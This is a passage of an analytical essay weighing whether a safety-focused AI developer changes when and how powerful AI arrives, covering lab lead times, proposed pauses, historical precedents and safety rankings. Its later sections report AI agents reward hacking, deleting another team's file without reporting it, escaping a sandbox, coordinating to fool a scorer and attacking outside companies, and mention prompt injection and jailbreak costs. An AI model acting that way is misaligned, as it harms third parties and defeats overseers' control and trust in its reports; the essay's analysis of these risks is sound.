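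### How far behind are the others?

The best evidence for the timing claim is that the leading developers are close together. In November 2026 Dario Amodei estimated that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He had a reason to stress how close the race is, since he was explaining why a six-week delay at Anthropic was a substantial sacrifice.

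Outside measurements also show small gaps. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each one, he found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

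These figures compare public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the true gaps could be longer. But even if the lag were a year, a company that stayed out to keep a capability from the world would not delay it for long.

A bigger problem with using these gaps to support the timing claim is that the proprietary models in Raschka's December comparison are all versions of Claude. Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Fable 5.1, Amazon Ergo had matched Claude Fable 5, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the field. So the 93 days measure how quickly another company reached a level that Anthropic had already shown to be possible. Followers can copy a leader's products, hire its staff or train on its models' outputs, so they might have taken longer without Anthropic.

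Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose Anthropic is 24 months from powerful AI and its nearest rival is 27 months away.

| What happens to the rival if Anthropic doesn't exist | When the rival gets there | Delay to powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| It works at the same speed | 27 months | 3 months |
| It works 10% more slowly, with nobody to copy or chase | 30 months | 6 months |
| It works 10% faster, with Anthropic's staff and investors | 24.5 months | about 2 weeks |

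The two companies are three months apart in every row, but that gap alone is not enough to tell what would change if one of them were absent.

The gaps may not stay small, either. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (November 2026) reported that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as in the previous year. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If a company's own models do much of its research, the company with the best models could widen its lead. Its absence would then delay the field by more than past gaps suggest.

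### If everyone who was worried left

Holden Karnofsky makes a much bolder version of the timing claim. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's former employer, and now works at Anthropic. In an interview with Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, he considered what would happen if everyone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous stayed away from AI companies. He expected "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down". He said that plenty of people want to win and don't share these worries, and that they would take the investment and much of the talent.

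Karnofsky thinks a mass departure of careful people would slow AI development somewhat. He thinks some of them work on making AI more capable only because they care about safety, so there would be less talent in total if they left. Other things being equal, he would welcome the slower pace, but he opposes a mass departure because he thinks losing careful people would do more harm than the extra time would do good.

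Karnofsky's wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, which gives him a large financial stake in the company. That is a reason to check his claim rather than dismiss it, but he gives no estimate to check. He is judging how replaceable a very large group of skilled people is, and Kuhn and 80,000 Hours both found that people tend to overestimate replaceability even for single jobs. The group would include the founders and many of the senior researchers of the company that now leads the field. It would be surprising if losing all of them slowed AI development only slightly, though "slightly" is vague and Karnofsky might count a year's delay as slight.

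Karnofsky thinks that the people worried about AI can't slow it down by leaving the field, but he does not hold that nobody can. He told Wiblin that he sees no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy, and that high assurance would require everybody to follow the same rules.

### A six-week delay that buys two or three days

In December 2026, after Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model, Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, according to the AI Futures Project's modelling, the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He thought this was a slight underestimate.

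The project's forecasts come from a simulation in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The simulation tracks effective compute, computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and the forecasters set how much of it AI needs to reach each milestone. One milestone is when a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to set the requirement for this milestone by measuring how much AI already speeds up programmers and extrapolating. They used to extrapolate from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knows what length would amount to full automation. The forecasters can then run the simulation with and without a given policy and compare when the milestones arrive.

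The figure of 2 to 3 days depends on Anthropic's other research continuing. Anthropic delayed only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. During those six weeks, its researchers could still run experiments and improve their methods, with help from existing models.

Gould and Bostock (2026) found a similar effect in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, which used the project's model to test a different policy. Amodei had proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly worse.

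The forecasters modelled a short delay to one stage of Anthropic's work. Their result of 2 to 3 days is small largely because Anthropic itself keeps going, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic hardly affects the timing of powerful AI. The estimate also doesn't show whether rivals would fill the gap if Anthropic stopped altogether.

The estimate is also less precise than it looks, because it is the median of a wide range of simulated outcomes. In August 2026 even the most aggressive of the project's forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's figures then implied. Lifland and colleagues admit that they don't yet know why their model was wrong.

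### Technologies that people have held back

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued against the joint-action claim years before AI companies began to talk about slowing down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she complained that people who feared extinction from AI would happily try to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet thought it delusional to attempt to coordinate a slowdown. She thought both tasks were hard and saw no good reason to judge them by such different standards.

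Her main evidence is that people often hold back valuable technologies because of safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, geoengineering, genetically modified food and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have avoided editing the genes of human embryos for reproduction, without an explicit agreement to do so. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who did it.

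Some of these restraints were foolish, and the vaccine ban may have led to many deaths, but they are still good evidence for Grace's claim that restraint is possible. She also doubts that economic forces are as strong as people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

Grace also identifies an error that leads people from the eventual claim to the joint-action claim. They notice that nobody can hold AI back forever and conclude that any delay is worthless, but a ten-year delay might be enough to learn how to align powerful AI.

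Few of the technologies on Grace's list offered a quick advantage over a rival, which is the list's weakness. A country that edits embryos has to wait a generation for any benefit, while a company with a better AI model can sell it the same week. Grace answers that a technology that might kill its owner isn't much of an advantage either, and she uses a simple game to show this.

Two players can each build AI or hold back. Building costs 1 unit. If only one player builds and the world survives, that player takes 10 units from the other. If anybody builds, there is also a chance of a disaster that costs both players 10 units. With a 50% chance of disaster, the average payoffs to you are:

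| | Your rival builds | Your rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

With these payoffs, if the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%, a developer does best to match its rival, so if both hold back, neither has a reason to start. Below 45%, it does best to build regardless of what the rival does, and above 90%, it does best never to build.

Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, and in the game extinction is no worse than losing the race. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, building alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of disaster passes about 8%. In a survey Grace cites, the median machine learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%. Whether rivals will "build it anyway" may therefore depend on their beliefs about the danger and about each other, which can change.

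However, the players have to roughly agree on the chance of disaster. A rival who thinks it is 1% will build in either version of the game, and Karnofsky's strongest point is that such rivals exist.

### Who could slow it down?

AI development depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print their finest features. Only a small number of companies can afford to train a frontier model, and they compete for the same researchers. A few governments acting together could do a lot to restrict the supply of advanced chips.

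Only governments have this power, and it will weaken as better algorithms get more out of each chip and as China makes more of its own. But defenders of the joint-action claim still have to explain why no government can use it. That is awkward for Amodei, who supports American export controls on chips to China. Anybody who thinks those controls work already believes that policy can slow down a determined competitor.

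Amodei accepts only part of the joint-action claim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants democratic governments and companies to control its pace together and the United States to coordinate with China on safety. He can consistently think that joint action could slow AI but not stop it. But if a joint slowdown is feasible, powerful AI will not necessarily arrive "about as soon" whatever anyone does. Its timing depends partly on what companies such as Anthropic agree to and lobby for.

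Lifland thinks more is possible. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement, because making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. So even an advocate of a pause would eventually rely on the argument that others will build it anyway, but he wants governments to test whether it is true first.

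By September 2026 the companies themselves were considering a slowdown. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, described rare agreement among the major laboratories, though other forces were still pushing for acceleration. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) collected experts' assessments of what the companies' leaders had committed to.

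OpenAI's chief scientist then suggested that laboratories adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which presented the company's own data, offered to collaborate on shared measures, and listed three drawbacks of OpenAI's preferred measure. This is far from a binding limit, but it is a change from 2025, when Karnofsky said that too many of the players did not want to slow down. By the end of 2026, two of the most important players said they wanted to.

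### What earlier cases show

The Manhattan Project is the most famous case of scientists building a terrible weapon because they feared someone worse would build it first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, reasoned that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. He joined Los Alamos in early 1944.

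The German programme was far behind. The German army concluded in 1942 that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war, and German physicists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg in November 1944 that showed how little progress the Germans had made. Rotblat left the project that December, and historians usually name him as the only scientist to leave on moral grounds.

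Almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested a bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August. In an essay forty years later, Rotblat recalled the reasons his colleagues had given for staying. Some were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save lives by ending the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers.

The Manhattan Project shows that a reasonable fear of a rival can be wrong for years. It also shows that a project can continue after its original justification is gone, because by the time the German threat disappeared, the people involved had other reasons to finish. The claim that others would eventually build the bomb was true, since the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. But Soviet scientists used stolen American designs, so the American project helped produce the next rival.

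AI developers know far more about their rivals than Rotblat did, because anyone can test a competitor's public models. The competitors are close, so a careful developer today is unlikely to be racing a rival that doesn't exist, although it could still misjudge what rivals have in private or how they would respond to an offer to slow down. Stopping is also harder now. One government ran the Manhattan Project and could have ordered it to end, whereas several competing companies build frontier AI and have investors and customers who want them to continue. Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb, which fits the idea that one scientist is replaceable, but we can't infer from it what would have happened if a large share of the senior staff had left with him.

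Molecular biologists are a more hopeful example, also on Grace's list. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. Researchers in a competitive field complied without a world government to enforce the pause. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, and the American government issued formal guidelines the next year.

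This is good evidence that a joint delay can work when researchers share a worry. But the delay was short, there were few researchers, and most relied on public funding, so the funders could enforce the rules. AI developers would have to give up much more than these researchers did, since no company would have lost billions by waiting then, and no country feared that a rival would use the experiments to dominate it.

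Biological weapons better support the view that rivals will always go ahead. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the treaty, which did not provide for inspections, and secretly expanded its own programme despite the American withdrawal. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, but the Russian government did not admit the cause until 1992.

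Soviet cheating doesn't show that the United States should have kept its biological weapons programme. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and making more anthrax would not have made the Soviet stockpile safer. A careful AI developer has a stronger case for continuing if, as it claims, its work makes other developers' systems safer. Cheating might also be harder to hide in AI, because training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of chips from a handful of suppliers, whereas a biological weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine factory. Better algorithms would be harder for inspectors to detect than chips.

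### A prophecy that fulfils itself

Some critics argue that calling powerful AI inevitable helps make it so. The sociologist Robert Merton, who popularised the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, gave the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and rush to withdraw their money.

Something similar could happen with AI. A government that thinks nobody can slow AI down won't spend effort trying. An engineer who thinks the same has less reason to refuse a job building it. Investors fund a new developer because they expect the others to continue, and the others then point to the new developer as a reason to hurry. Grace describes how people who worried about AI treated even discussing a slowdown as almost taboo. If she is right, the people most motivated to attempt restraint didn't find out whether it could work because they believed it was hopeless.

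Mowshowitz applies part of this objection to Anthropic in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), arguing that the company is racing to superintelligence so that it can also lead a race to the top on safety, and that this prompts other companies to join both races. Amodei concedes part of the point, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

Nobody has measured how much the belief that powerful AI is inevitable has contributed to the race, but that belief can't be the whole explanation. Google was working on AI before OpenAI's founders made their argument, and AI that can do valuable work would attract money even if everyone thought its development could be stopped. The objection also doesn't show that a careful developer is wrong about its rivals today. In the same way, a customer who expects a bank to fail during a run may well be right, and can't save the bank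 by leaving their money in it.

But the head of a leading AI company has far more influence over whether AI is built than most customers have over the run. When Amodei says that stopping AI is infeasible, legislators and rivals may treat his opinion as evidence and act on it. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. It would then have to persuade the same legislators and rivals that stopping was feasible after all.

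## How much depends on who builds it

Suppose somebody is certain to build powerful AI soon. A careful developer still has no reason to be the one who builds it unless its system would be less dangerous than the alternative. Whether the builder makes a difference depends on the danger, and people who worry about AI usually have one of three in mind:

- Loss of control: the system pursues goals that nobody meant to give it, and people can't correct it or switch it off.
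- Misuse: the system does what a user asks, and the user wants to make a biological weapon or attack a hospital's computers.
- Concentration of power: the system works as its owner wants, and the owner uses it to dominate everyone else.

A builder's intentions matter for misuse, because developers know many ways to make misuse harder. They can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, screen conversations with a second model, check who their customers are, and decline to publish a model that anyone could download and strip of its safeguards. These measures cost money or annoy honest customers, so a developer that cares more about preventing misuse will probably do more of them.

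A developer's intentions also matter for concentration of power, because whoever controls a very capable system decides how to use it. Askell and colleagues, for example, ask Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. A developer that hoped to seize power would not ask its system to refuse such help.

Loss of control is different, because a developer can want to align a system without knowing how. A kind doctor in 1750 bled patients much as a callous one did, since neither knew what was making them ill. If nobody knows how to align a system far more capable than people, a careful developer's system might escape as easily as a careless one's. The careful developer may be quicker to notice that its methods are failing, and to stop. But then people are safer because it didn't build the system, which weakens the argument for building.

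These dangers are also connected. A developer that can't control its model can't count on it to refuse a terrorist or a would-be dictator. Who builds the model matters most if alignment turns out to be manageable, because the model will then do what its controller wants.

### The case that the builder hardly matters

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if any group builds superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's, it will kill everyone on Earth. Their claim covers a conscientious company as much as a reckless one. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, and Soares is its president.

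Their argument starts with AI training, in which developers adjust billions of numbers until a model's outputs score well. Nobody understands the result well enough to tell what goals the model has. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, so a model may end up with strange ones that only become apparent once it has more options. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which shaped humans to seek energy-rich food, yet humans invented calorie-free sweeteners.

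A superintelligence with strange goals would have no particular reason to keep people alive, and it would have other uses for the energy and materials they need. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would win any conflict and that developers would get only one chance to align it. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it. Every earlier test would involve a weaker system that could not have taken over, so an alignment method could pass all of them and still fail on the first system able to take over.

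If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, most of a careful company's advantages matter little. The company trains its models much as its rivals do and has the same gaps in its knowledge. It may test more thoroughly and worry more, but neither would be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty that stops everyone from building powerful AI, and they see little value in more careful competitors.

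Their claim is narrower than the title suggests. It covers only superintelligence, so a careful developer could still make a less capable system much safer than a rival's, and some of those systems might count as powerful AI. They also think people could eventually learn to align superintelligence, but they don't expect a company to manage it any time soon.

Critics reply that evolution is a poor comparison, because it could not inspect an animal's brain, foresee new situations or retrain an animal that was going wrong. Developers can do all three to some extent. Critics also doubt that there is only one chance. If AI improves gradually, the last harmless model may be similar enough to the first dangerous one for lessons to carry over. These are good reasons to doubt that extinction is nearly certain, but weaker reasons to think it unlikely, and the argument about gradual improvement weakens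 as AI progress speeds up.

### Risk as a result of choices

Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the size of the risk from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. In his view, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He adds that well-made AI could be one of the best defences against AI that others made carelessly.

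Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people's choices matter, since they want people to choose not to build superintelligence. They disagree with Amodei about whether any other choice a developer can make now would be enough. Amodei's optimism rests partly on what researchers can learn from current models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that slowing down for alignment made little sense in 2023, when studying the available models was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now considers current models a rich source of evidence about what goes wrong, and thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

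The crux is whether the failures researchers can study today are the same kind as the failures that would matter in a superintelligence. Nobody can check this directly before a superintelligence exists. Fixing a fault in a current model is some evidence for Amodei's view, but it is not strong evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, who would expect many such successes before the final failure.

Even if Amodei is right, the difference premise doesn't follow. The risk could depend on developers' choices without depending much on who the developers are, because competition might push them all towards the same choices. Similarly, if governments required every developer to hold back dangerous models, the risk would fall no matter who built them, and the world would have less need of an especially careful company. The difference premise requires that developers behave differently, and some of their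 differences are measurable.

### How often their models cheat

In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, launched a public record of its results. One test covers reward hacking, where an AI agent cheats on a task to get credit for it. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, for example by running programs and editing files.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which each model attempts 25 scenarios across 11 simulated working environments. Gray Swan runs each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

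The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. These are nine of the 20 models in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
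| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Grok 4.7 cheated about twelve times as often as Claude Fable 5.2, and the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cheating has some bearing on loss of control, because an agent that breaks rules to reach a goal shows a mild form of the behaviour people fear in more capable systems. Faisal also cites Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

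But the order doesn't follow how much each company talks about danger. Anthropic's best models ranked behind four of OpenAI's, though that gap may not mean much, since the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The xAI result is harder to dismiss. Musk founded the company while warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and its model cheated in half of its runs, so a founder's fear of AI seems to be a poor guide to how the company's models behave.

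Cheating rates also vary widely within companies. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5, and more often than Gemini 4 Neon. Google and Anthropic presumably changed little as companies between models, so much of the variation must come from how they trained each model and what it was capable of. This is better evidence for Amodei's claim that choices matter than for the claim that the builder matters.

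A low score is limited reassurance, because the test uses ordinary tasks and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would at work. Rankings also change with the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Gray Swan also has ties to the industry. It pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers. The *OpenAI Report Card* mentions that Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. OpenAI's first place would be more convincing from a tester with no such tie, though the tie is no reason to think the results are wrong, and Gray Swan publishes the data for each model.

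### How easily people can misuse them

Developers differ even more in how well they prevent misuse. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to get each of four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The costs differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack the testers ran, and they found no general method of defeating either model's safeguards for less than an estimated $14,000. The testers defeated the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro far more cheaply.

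This is what one would expect if a builder's priorities matter for misuse. Unfortunately, an attacker can choose which model to attack, which is why FAR.AI's subtitle is "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". Good safeguards on Claude do little to stop somebody who can get the same help from Grok. They do more when Claude can help with something no other model can, but Raschka's comparison suggests such an advantage lasts only a few months.

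To protect the public for longer than its lead lasts, a careful developer would therefore have to get other developers to improve their safeguards as well.

### How the companies compare

Tests of models don't cover how companies make decisions. The broadest independent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The panel worked from public material and companies' answers to a survey, with evidence up to 3 June. Some of its grades were:

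| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C− | B− | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | F |
| xAI | F | F | D | F |

Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six areas, so the company that says the most about safety also had the best-rated practices. This supports the difference premise. Stated concern was a worse guide to practice at some other companies. The Future of Life Institute found that public reassurances from leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation.

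Existential safety, or preparation for extreme risks such as loss of control, was the industry's weakest area. Anthropic and OpenAI tied at D+, and six of the nine companies failed. The panel judged the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate", and some reviewers objected that methods of spotting dangerous behaviour don't prevent it. A developer can choose to publish more or give its board more power, but controlling a superintelligence requires knowledge it can't get just by choosing to. The grades are roughly what one would expect if every company lacks that knowledge.

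The grades are judgements about preparation, not measurements of risk. The index also rewards openness, which makes a company easier to assess but does not necessarily make its models safer. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI and organised the call for a pause that Musk signed in 2023. A more optimistic panel might have given every company higher marks on existential safety, but optimism alone would not be a reason to rank them differently.

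### Agents that got out

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of an environment that should have kept them offline and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Faisal puts the number of agents at roughly 1,200. They should have worked separately, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and looked for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. The incident caused little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

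Anthropic had failures of the same kind. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that agents from both companies reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into other companies. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* says that Claude models began hacking outside targets in three of Anthropic's evaluations. Amodei acknowledges the Anthropic incidents and describes them as less severe. He also warns against treating the attack on Hugging Face as one company's failure, and says that every frontier developer should act as if it had happened to them.

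Outside testers have seen similar behaviour. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents running on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. The UK government's AI Security Institute also measured cheating in its cybersecurity tests, counting any action that broke the rules or went outside the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, cheated at least once without being prompted to. When asked about it afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

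This doesn't contradict Gray Swan's low figures, because a model that rarely cheats can still cheat at some point in a long series of difficult tests. But it is a reason to be careful with the ranking. OpenAI had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test less than five months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI may have fixed a great deal in that time, or a test of everyday tasks may be a poor guide to what large groups of agents do under pressure, or both. The incidents at both companies suggest that neither yet has reliable control of its agents, despite caring about safety.

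### Should democracies build it first?

Governments and companies also apply the difference premise to countries, arguing that democracies must build powerful AI before authoritarian states do. Amodei gives this as one of his reasons for rejecting a halt, writing in September 2026 that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

The risk of concentrated power is the best reason to care who builds powerful AI. A dictator with obedient AI could watch every citizen and would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who have sometimes brought dictators down by refusing orders. A large enough lead in AI might also let the dictator dominate other countries. Such power would be safer with an elected government, which is checked by courts, newspapers and voters, but it would still be risky because elected leaders could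 use AI to escape those checks.

The main reply is that losing control would be equally bad whoever won the race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) accept that a state might use superintelligence to dominate the world, but point out that a superintelligence that escaped control might dominate the world itself. An American system would then be no better for Americans than a Chinese one.

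Rendall and colleagues describe two further dangers of a race between the United States and China. The United States might start the race and lose it, or the race might lead to war. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles and planes, so both sides might misjudge their strength and expect to win. A country that feared a sudden breakthrough by its rival might strike early in a crisis or let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues also think that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If so, American efforts to win could prompt China to start racing.

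Even if developers in both countries had the same chance of losing control, it would still matter who won in the cases where they kept it. But the reply shows that a lead isn't worth having if a country gets it by cutting safety work and making loss of control much more likely. People who share Yudkowsky and Soares's view of the odds should care very little which country wins. Amodei thinks developers can make the risk very small, so he has much more reason to care.

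We also can't tell how careful developers are from their country's politics. The Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to one company each from the United States, China and Europe, and France's Mistral scored lowest. American companies held the top four places, but xAI, also American, ranked below two Chinese companies. Reviewers also criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. Anthropic limits the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but a democratic government with a careful supplier can still use AI in ways many people would consider abuses of power.

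The national argument is also weaker support for Anthropic than it looks, because OpenAI and Google are American too and not far behind. If Anthropic had withdrawn in late 2026, another American company would probably have led the field. Wanting a democracy to win is a reason for somebody in a democracy to build powerful AI, and since several companies already are, it doesn't give a careful developer a reason to join them.

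## How a careful developer can change what its rivals do

A careful developer that can't replace its rivals can still try to improve how they behave. Anthropic's "race to the top" has this aim. As Amodei describes it, "market-like forces" spread responsible practices through the industry. He says the phrase doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Karnofsky goes into more detail in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, his interview with Wiblin. He thinks a frontier company can reduce risk in three ways:

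- Develop safety measures that are cheap enough for rivals to adopt without falling behind.
- Attract recruits by being responsible, so that rivals have to compete on responsibility too.
- Inform the world about how its models behave, whatever its rivals do.

Karnofsky thinks a company can do all of this much better if its models are the most powerful or the most popular. But some of it might need only access to frontier models, which a university or government institute can get without building any, and whatever needs only access isn't a reason to build powerful AI.

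### Research that needs frontier models

The most direct way to help other developers is to find out how capable models go wrong, work out a fix and publish it. Anthropic's 2023 claim that researchers must build large models to do this well is true of only some research.

Researchers can study how a model behaves by using it, as Gray Swan and FAR.AI did in their tests, but to study its internal workings or retrain it they need its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In 2023 this was a good argument for a company like Anthropic, because the best models that outsiders could download were far weaker than the best proprietary ones. By December 2026, on Raschka's measure, the downloadable models were only about three months behind. An outside group with enough computing power can now study the internal workings of a far more capable model than any Anthropic had when it made the argument.

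One of Karnofsky's examples is a way to reduce reward hacking. Researchers tell a model during training that cheating is fine, and tell it afterwards that they want the task done properly. This is meant to avoid teaching the model to cheat against instructions, and Karnofsky says it apparently works to some extent. Outsiders can try this on an open-weight model, but not in a frontier developer's main training run. Karnofsky also wants Anthropic to study what an unreleased model does when the company's own engineers use it, which outsiders can't observe.

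So some safety research does need a frontier developer, but that doesn't mean the world needs another one, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ safety researchers too. A developer can also let outsiders do such research, as Anthropic did in late 2026 when it gave independent evaluators much the same access as its employees. Anthropic's best argument here is that other companies might not have done the research, or let anyone else do it. Karnofsky doesn't claim that good safety work can happen only at Anthropic. Wiblin reports that Karnofsky thinks outside groups can have just as much impact.

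### Safety measures cheap enough to copy

Safety work takes money, staff and time, a burden people in the field call the safety tax. A company that takes on too much of this burden may fall behind rivals that don't. Karnofsky proposes spending heavily on research at the start until a safety measure becomes cheap, much as subsidised research helped make solar power competitive with coal.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a good example. These models screen users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous content, such as help with biological weapons. Anthropic developed them to meet a standard in its own Responsible Scaling Policy and put the full set of safeguards into use in May 2025. When it announced the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) reported that some other companies had introduced similar classifiers.

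A university laboratory could have invented a classifier like this, but rivals could have dismissed it as impractical. That is harder to do when a successful competitor uses it on a popular product. To have this effect, a developer needs to be a serious competitor, though not necessarily the leader.

However, rivals have been slow to follow. More than a year after Anthropic showed that a well-guarded model could sell, FAR.AI still found much weaker safeguards at xAI and Google.

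The methods that have spread furthest also make models more useful. Karnofsky mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Almost every developer uses some version of it. Some people argue from this that it is a commercial innovation rather than a safety measure. It could be both, but a method that improves the product will spread without a careful developer to promote it. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published an influential version in 2017, before Anthropic existed.

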